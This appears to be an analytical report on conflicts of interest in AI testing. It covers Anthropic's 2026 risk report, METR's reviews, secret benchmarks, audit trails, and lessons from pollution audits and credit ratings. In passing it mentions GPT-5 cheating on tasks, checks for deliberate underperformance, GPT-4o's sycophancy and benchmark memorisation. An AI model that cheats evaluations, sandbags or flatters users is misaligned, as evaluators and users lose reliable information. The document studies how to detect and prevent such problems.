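According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, and revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the new information alarming but thanked Anthropic for publishing things it didn't have to disclose. Both reactions are fair. A company that wanted only to look safe could have fixed the filters quietly, but for eleven months Anthropic's earlier safety ratings had relied on protection that was partly missing.

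*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, so the veto did no visible harm in this case. But readers would never see a vetoed review, so published reviews can't show how often a veto matters.

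### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR disagreed most seriously with the August report about how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, so extra staff or computing power alone would not count, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as recording critical development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

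In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

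At 1.97, a year of work falls about eleven days short of two years' progress. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. When METR later estimated the acceleration from benchmark scores, its main figure was 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The public statement was narrowly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right, because a reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3.

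METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's complaint was therefore that the public wording hid how close the call was.

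METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust it on much of the supporting evidence.

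Anthropic mostly accepted these findings. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's assessment. She declined to give the committee the unredacted version because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

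By then, Anthropic had changed its position on the threshold. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction.

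The error in the August wording spared Anthropic an awkward announcement and the duties attached to it. But a company seeking investors might also want to advertise that its research has doubled in speed. Anthropic also had a scientific reason for caution, since it thought its estimate was probably too high. And it gave METR the private figures that exposed the difference, which suggests it was not trying to hide the number.

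### Faster tests and smaller launches

Automation is the developers' best answer to complaints about short testing periods. It works well for the number of trials, since a machine that can run 1,000 overnight removes most of the problem in the table above. AI can also read records that no human team would get through. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. But METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and automation could not have supplied those answers.

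Automation saves less time on interpreting results than on running tests. If a company spends five days running tests and five days studying the results, making the runs ten times faster shortens the whole process from 10 days to 5.5. If a manager hears that testing is now ten times faster and allows two days for everything, only a day and a half remains for analysis that still takes five. Automation also can't run a test that nobody has written. In April 2025, OpenAI could not have discovered the sycophancy by repeating its fixed tests, however many times it ran them. Anthropic had a related problem by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, because its best task-based tests for automated R&D had become too easy to distinguish stronger models.

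A developer can also release a model in stages, so that a mistake affects fewer people. OpenAI held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features in 2024 to continue its safety work. But a small first stage reveals a problem only if someone recognises it. Suppose 1,000 users have one conversation each with a model that goes wrong 1% of the time, and one in 20 of the people affected complains. The chance that nobody complains is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%. With a million users, the company could expect 500 complaints. This may help explain why OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its A/B test but saw it within two days of the full launch. Flattered users would also have been less likely to complain.

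A staged release also needs a way to withdraw the model. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that lets people download a model's weights can't recall them. Limiting the number of customers barely reduces risks from a model's use inside the company, such as a runaway acceleration of research, because the first stage of release is to the company's own staff.

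### Did pressure change a result?

Outsiders can often find out when testing began, which version the testers had, and when the report appeared. They can also rerun some tests on the released model with more attempts. A large difference would show that the original result was wrong, but not that the deadline caused the error, because the same staff might have missed the problem even with another month.

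None of the cases so far fully proves that a release deadline caused an error in a company's testing or reporting. In 2024, there was an admission that a deadline had cut into the time for testing, but no error is known. In 2025, OpenAI admitted an error but didn't say whether a deadline contributed to it. The August risk report contained a misleading sentence that the company stood to gain from, but no launch depended on it.

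METR's experience comes closest to a comparison of short and long investigations. It had ten business days for Mythos 5.1 and about eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, for its later study of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. By the end, most of its members believed in a doubling, and their colleague Ajeya Cotra concluded from their report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But the extra access may have mattered more than the extra weeks, because METR also had far more internal data for the longer study, including scores for unreleased models. Adding those models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

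A developer could separate the two by continuing its pre-launch tests after the launch, with the same staff, model version and access. If testers regularly found dangers they had missed before the launch, the testing period was too short. If they found them mainly in models that had launched on a tight schedule, the schedule would be the likely cause. The developer would have to publish the later results even when they were embarrassing, and say how many attempts it had made before and after the launch.

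## Secret test sets, audit trails and fixed reporting rules

An evaluator gains from keeping quiet about an inflated score when the benefit it would lose by reporting it (G) and the cost of checking (C) together exceed the expected loss from exposure (p × L). Many proposals for better AI testing do little to reduce G because they don't change who employs or pays the evaluator. They change the test or the paperwork to make errors rarer, cheaper to check (a lower C) or more likely to be exposed (a higher p).

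### Questions the developer hasn't seen

A developer can't train on questions it has never had, so a secret test set leaves less inflation for anyone to keep quiet about. But the questions are hard to keep secret. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a commercial model means sending its developer every question in full, whereas people who sit an exam remember little of it. The developer may store the questions, so an evaluator can be sure a question is secret only the first time it uses that question to test the developer's models.

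Replacing some questions each round limits the damage from a leak and helps to detect it. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions and replaces 125 before every round. A developer's model could still have memorised the other 375, but the evaluator can compare the model's results on old and new questions. If both sets are equally hard and the model could answer half of them unaided, a gap of about 10 points would be clear evidence of a leak, though smaller leaks could go unnoticed. To produce that gap, the model would have to remember the answers to about 75 old questions, which would raise its overall score by 7.5 points.

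Sometimes the gap is much larger. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Replacing old questions raises p if the evaluator publishes the scores on old and new questions separately. An evaluator that publishes only the total can find a leak without disclosing it.

Another approach keeps the test questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The model ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Before uploading anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software to confirm that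 it will run only what both have approved. The evaluator then receives summary scores.

The encryption holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so MLCommons had to trust that the chip makers wouldn't help Google.

An earlier design, *Attestable Audits* (2025), would also let users confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. That would raise the chance of discovering a swap like Meta's with Llama 4 Maverick.

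### What secrecy costs

Anyone can check a public test for wrong answers and unfair marking. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of its tasks. Outsiders can't check a secret test this way, so they have to trust the evaluator more.

In the earlier example, with G = 10, C = 2 and L = 40, the evaluator did better by staying silent about an error if exposure was less than 30% likely. If outsiders have a 40% chance of spotting an error in a public test but a 20% chance in a secret one, the same evaluator would report the error only if the test were public. So although secrecy reduces leaks, it can leave an evaluator's other errors uncorrected.

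Truong and colleagues propose to keep a benchmark's content private: the questions, the answers, the marking rules and the method for combining marks into a score. They would publish its design, which consists of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

Their main example is the SAT, a US college admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades. Other researchers can criticise those studies without seeing next year's questions. Stanford publishes almost everything about HELM, its collection of language-model tests, which makes HELM easy to check but means its questions can end up in models' training data. Scale AI keeps more of its leaderboards' content and design private.

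Truong and colleagues acknowledge objections from both sides. Some researchers want everything public because they think any hidden part favours people with special access. They would deal with leaks by constantly adding questions. Others would keep everything secret and accept that nobody can reproduce the results.

If the method for combining marks is secret, as proposed, a conflicted evaluator could change the weights after seeing which customer's model would come first. Hiding the weights does have a benefit, since in some economic models a developer that doesn't know them spreads its effort over more skills. But the evaluator could keep that benefit by fixing the weights in advance and publishing them later.

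### How a private test can widen the gap

Private tests may also measure something slightly different from the public ones they replace. Dave and colleagues explored this in their simulated market, which has six AI companies, an evaluator, news media, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. The simulation covers 40 months, and the evaluator is using 13 benchmarks by the end. Each company's model has a true level in six skills, such as reasoning, knowledge and communication. Each benchmark weights these skills differently, and each group of customers needs a different mix of them.

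The researchers define the gap for each benchmark as the published score minus customer satisfaction. Satisfaction depends on the model's true skills, and customers count for more if their needs resemble what the benchmark measures. A positive gap means that the score overstates how well the model serves those customers.

When the evaluator moved from all-public to all-private tests, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Language models made the companies' decisions in these runs. When simple fixed rules made the decisions instead, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

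The cause was a change in weights. The clinical benchmark mainly measures knowledge, but its private version shifted some weight to reasoning, where the companies' models were stronger. Suppose a model scores 70 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, and the private test moves 15% of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning. Its score rises by three points (0.15 × 20), although the model is no more useful to a doctor.

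Secrecy alone had no consistent effect. When the private tests kept the public weights, the gap widened in 40–70% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The benefit on the other ten benchmarks therefore also came from the changed weights.

Dave and colleagues call the simulation a source of hypotheses because their choices shape the result. They decided how the private weights would differ from the public ones and calculated customer satisfaction without asking any real customers. With a different opening set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. The simulation also treats contamination as part of the change in weights, so it can't show how much a private test would help by stopping leaks.

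They did not check whether any real benchmark behaves like the clinical one. An evaluator with public and private versions of a test could start by giving both to the same models and seeing whether the private version favours models that are strong in some other skill.

### Commitments made before the results

An evaluator can publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, to prove that it didn't change a secret test. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. The evaluator publishes the hash of its questions, marking rules and weights before testing, and the files themselves afterwards. Anyone can then check that the files match the hash.

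This makes discovery more likely and takes almost no extra effort. But an evaluator could commit to ten sets of weights and later reveal only the convenient one, another form of best-of-N selection. To prevent this, the list of commitments has to be public, and the evaluator has to reveal every one.

Evaluators can also tune the prompts and settings. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) studied a related problem in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. Researchers who use a language model to classify data can keep changing the prompt until they get the answer they want. The paper proposes registering the whole procedure publicly, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

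They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which is about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, they tried it on the next model released, and the false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also preregistered a trial of their own, in which six of seven false results did not carry over.

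The diary figure is weak evidence. A result counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. On 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time and fail to repeat it 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% the researchers measured. They deliberately set the threshold low to catch small shifts, and also tried others. The peer-review result is more convincing because the right answer there is zero.

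For AI benchmarks, the remedy has to start earlier, because a developer's staff can use a new model well before its release. They would have to commit to their prompts and settings before training ends, or let an outsider choose them. They could register danger thresholds in the same way, which would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic.

### Supervised tests with many question writers

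*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines secret questions, replacement and hashes in a supervised exam for AI. In its prototype, PeerBench, many people each submit a private test with a scoring program and commit to both with a hash. Every registered model takes each test once. At least three reviewers see a small random part of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2, and higher-rated tests count for more in the ranking. When a test retires, PeerBench publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

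With many writers, a developer gains less by influencing any one of them. Suppose 20 writers have equal weight and one writes questions that raise a favoured model's score on them by 40 points. The model's overall score rises by only two points, and the other 19 results make the odd one easy to spot. Writers and reviewers also put down a deposit that they lose for misconduct, so the design raises both L and p.

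But a PeerBench reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings follow the consensus. Reviewers can see the other ratings of the same test, so the easiest way to build a good reputation is to copy them. The reputation of a test's writer also affects how much the test counts. Under the published formula, a test that reviewers rate 0 gets a weight of 0.6 if its writer has the highest reputation, which is more than the 0.56 given to a test rated 0.8 whose writer has no reputation.

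Timing causes a harder problem. The fairest comparison would use a test that was finished before any of the models appeared, given to all of them at once, and never reused. That requires a constant supply of good questions, makes developers wait for the next test, and prevents direct comparison with models that took an earlier one. PeerBench instead mostly tests models on request. Wohnig and colleagues accept that a new model's first score may be too high if its developer saw the questions when an earlier model took them.

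The paper proposing PeerBench suggests that submission fees and public funding could cover PeerBench's costs. If developers provide most of the money, PeerBench will need to keep them happy as customers, and it will again have an incentive to inflate scores.

### The same form for everyone

Standard reporting mainly makes checking easier, because outsiders can see how a test was run without having to work it out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

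Of the results the researchers examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, and no benchmark linked to a plan registered in advance. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. Outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database doesn't include.

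Leaderboard entries may not even name the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that only 61 had a single usable model label.

Scores from a second party are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Different settings could explain many of those differences, but readers can't check this when the settings aren't reported.

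Evaluation Cards show gaps in reporting but don't grade or penalize them. An evaluator with something to hide can leave a field blank without standing out much. Blank fields will become suspicious only when most honest evaluators fill them in.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which every leaderboard would need an audit trail. Each score would have to come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any requirements the instructions leave out, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would report a second score for those alone. Counting every leaked answer as wrong assumes that the model would have failed the leaked tasks, and the second score avoids that assumption.

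ClerkBench is a hypothetical benchmark that tests whether a model can correct company accounts in a spreadsheet. The last two rows of its audit trail add to Ganhotra's list because differences in settings and undisclosed funding have both misled readers before.

| Item | ClerkBench's entry |
|---|---|
| Review and removals | Three accountants read 520 draft tasks and removed 120: 74 had unclear instructions, 31 had wrong answers and 15 were duplicates |
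| Unstated requirements | In 28 of the remaining 400 tasks, the marking program accepts only one date format |
| Leakage | 300 tasks come from public exercises, and a web search found answers to 42 of them; the other 100 are new and unpublished |
| Scores | All tasks: 312 of 400 (78%). New tasks: 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Uncertainty | ±4 points on all tasks and ±9 on the new ones; nobody knows how many of the 300 public tasks were in the training data |
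| Settings | Model version and date, one attempt per task, 30-minute limit, spreadsheet software supplied |
| Money | The model's developer paid a third of the cost of writing the tasks |

A buyer who saw only the model's overall score of 78% would not know that it solved 82% of the older tasks and 66% of the new ones, or that the date format may have lowered its score by up to seven points. Chance would usually keep the gap between older and new tasks under about 10 points, so either some answers leaked or the new tasks are harder. A rival that scored 74% overall and 72% on the new tasks would have a lower overall score but lead by six points on the tasks less likely to have leaked, though a lead of that size on 100 tasks could easily be luck.

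At 15 minutes per task, the three accountants would have spent 390 hours on their review. If every leaderboard had to publish an audit trail, an evaluator could no longer avoid that work by saying nothing. Outsiders could also find errors more easily. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI announced the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without publishing its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores.

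He would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)". The company did not disclose what was in the test or who had vetted it, so nobody outside can check the score.

AI can do some of the reviewing. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that examines tasks one at a time for faults such as gaps in the instructions and weak marking rules. This could greatly reduce the cost of checking. But an automatic review might miss many of the faults that inflate scores, since OpenAI's AI agents flagged lenient tests much less often than its engineers did.

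Auditors also need to be able to write "unknown". In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine set-ups on a leaderboard for AI agents. For each, they checked three routes by which the answers could have reached the model: in training, during the test, or through the testing software. They would call a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and none of the 27 routes qualified. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the testing software. Their rule never treats missing evidence as a sign that a route is closed, whereas Anthropic had counted a blank survey answer as a "no".

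The audit couldn't show that any score was too high. Deciding what to record also took judgment. Two reviewers working separately agreed on only 90 of 117 entries before discussing them.

### A complete file on a poor test

Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. Ghaderi does not claim that papers with high scores have trustworthy results, and disclosure does not guarantee them. OpenAI documented its original review of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but later found serious flaws in the benchmark.

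A test can also be unfair even when every question and answer is correct. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each answer half of all possible questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of questions the first model failed, the first would score zero and the second 50%. Publishing a complete audit trail would not correct this comparison.

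ClerkBench could have a similar problem. None of its 400 tasks involves chasing missing invoices, and its audit trail wouldn't show whether real accounts clerks spend most of their day doing that. To test whether the scores reflect usefulness at work, someone would have to let clerks work with several models for a few weeks and check whether the models that helped most had the highest scores.

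## What worked when inspectors in other industries had the same conflict

Secret questions and audit trails don't change who an evaluator's client is. In 2009, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and a group of economists tried changing auditors' relationship with their clients in a randomised trial. Some auditors depended on the plants they inspected and others did not. AI testing still lacks a comparison like this.

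### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to file a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, whose team visited three times a year to measure pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes strict formal safeguards. Teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

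The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The old system continued at 240 of them. The other 233 got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
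- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

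| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because it also appeared within individual firms. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants in the reformed system. This is unusually good evidence that the auditors' errors came from what they stood to gain.

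Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 figure depends heavily on a few extreme plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

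The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A very dirty plant could therefore avoid the worst penalties by cutting its pollution substantially, even if it stayed above the limit.

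### Which part of the package did the work

The trial doesn't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got the same package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. An auditor who gets higher pay but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing more accurate work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even with some checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements has a reason to invent them.

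The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. Higher pay alone is a poor explanation for the honest reports, because measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit and the reformed system paid only 21,000 more than the old one.

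Gujarat then adopted only part of what it had tested. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, and plants still pay for the audits but at a fixed price. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the trial, the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecking by 2019. Its officials were scrutinising the audit reports instead, but that won't reveal an invented reading if the number is plausible. The 80% improvement came from the full package, so the version without rechecking may not do as well.

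India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 are vaguer. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors from plants they have ties to. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that nobody has to publish the audits, so outsiders would have trouble comparing the hired auditors with the assigned ones.

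### Garages with a reason to pass the car

In New York, private garages test vehicle emissions for a fixed price, but a driver who doesn't like one garage can go to another. A garage's main reward for passing a car is the customer's future repair business.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, was associated with a further but smaller increase in leniency. New garages, which had few regular customers and couldn't attract them with a cheaper test, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

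The researchers found that competition had the strongest effect on cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can rig by temporarily adjusting the engine or testing a cleaner car instead. Newer cars report faults through an onboard computer. Drivers in areas with many garages may have cleaner cars, but that alone wouldn't explain why competition mattered more for the test that is easier to rig. Still, the study has no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

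If a fixed fee were enough to make inspectors honest, New York's garages should have had little reason to be lenient. So taking the choice of inspector away from the client was probably an important part of Gujarat's reforms, although garages and pollution auditors differ in many other ways.

The example of the onboard computer suggests that making the measurement harder to fake could also help. The garage would still want to please its customer but would have fewer ways to do so.

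### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Investors use credit ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, because it can then borrow more cheaply. For a long time Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business, and many policymakers thought more competition would improve the ratings.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, the other two agencies' ratings went up and became less closely related to the interest investors demanded on the bonds.

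S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's share of the industry grew. In one calculation, companies that S&P rated as risky ("speculative grade") were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe ("investment grade") when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

Becker and Milbourn checked several other explanations. Fitch hadn't grown faster in industries that were borrowing more or making higher profits. Accounting figures predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, so those companies hadn't become harder to judge. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the relationship, controlling for the possibility that conditions in each industry had caused Fitch's growth. It compared the theory that competition inflates ratings with the rival theory that agencies won't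 risk their reputations by inflating them. Becker and Milbourn's results are therefore good reason to doubt that competition necessarily improves ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

They suggest that an agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, so it has less to protect if a new rival takes some of that profit. In the earlier model of silence, competition can lower L, the loss from exposure. It can also raise G, because a dissatisfied client can switch to another agency.

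Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. In 2011 Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap widened in those cases.

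Reforms in the United States mostly let clients keep choosing who inspected them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body, but Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, which three former heads of the financial regulator had supported. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required rating agencies to collect payment upfront. That makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the borrower can still take its next bond to another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

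Regulation may still have helped slightly. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found signs that agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings to gain market share when regulatory pressure was greater.

### Do more evaluators help?

The same study of government ratings found that competition doesn't always push ratings up. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share, even though DBRS itself seemed fairly lenient.

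A monopoly isn't a safe answer either. Duflo and colleagues accept that an evaluator with few competitors may have more reason to protect its reputation, but they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight. In Gujarat, many of the same firms worked under the existing and reformed systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the number of competing firms can't explain the difference.

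A strong competitor would help readers who stop trusting Arena. But if developers choose which ranking to advertise, more rankings give them more chances to find a flattering one.

A developer can overstate a model's ability even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose six evaluators test the same model, and each one's score has a typical random error of three points. If the developer quotes only the highest score, it will overstate the model's ability by nearly four points on average (1.27 × 3). Averaging all six scores reduces the typical error to 1.2 points, so readers need all six results, including any the developer would rather omit.

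The rule for combining the results matters too. Until July 2005, a widely used bond index classified each bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings, so a borrower gained nothing by winning over only one of them. The index then added Fitch and switched to the middle of the three ratings, so Fitch decided whether a bond was investment grade when S&P and Moody's disagreed. Using the worst result in AI safety tests would likewise remove the reward for finding one lenient evaluator. But one badly run test could then hold up a safe model, so someone would need to check surprising results before acting on them.

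### How Chicago caught teachers who cheated

Schoolteachers who supervise their own pupils' tests are in much the same position as developers who test their own models. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that teachers at California schools with large improvements could earn up to $25,000 extra, while in some other states whole staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of terrible results.

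Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms in Chicago's public schools each year. Cheating appeared to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They warned especially about rules with a sharp cut-off, where one more mark can change the consequences.

Their method looked for classes with both unexpected swings in scores and suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. For example, a class's scores might rise sharply one year and fall back the next, and many of its pupils might have given the same answers to the same few hard questions. A good teacher could cause the improvement, and pupils who learned the same lesson could give the same answers, but an honest class is less likely to show both signs than just one.

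Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes cheat. Each sign appears in 80% of the cheating classes and 5% of the honest ones, and the signs are independent. Looking only for score swings would flag 40 cheating classes and about 48 honest ones. Requiring both signs would flag 32 cheating classes and about two honest ones. This makes accusations far more reliable but misses 18 cheating classes, which is one reason to treat the method's estimate as a minimum.

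Students in the flagged classrooms then took a retest, monitored closely so that teachers couldn't alter the answers. Real gains should mostly remain on the retest, while gains from answers the teacher had corrected should disappear.

AI evaluators can combine signs in the same way. A large drop in score on new questions could mean that those questions are harder, but it is more suspicious if the model also writes out the old test word for word, as Baidu's ERNIE did. To combine these signs, evaluators need the model's answers to individual questions as well as its total score. For a retest to be convincing, someone other than the developer must also run it on the same version of the model.

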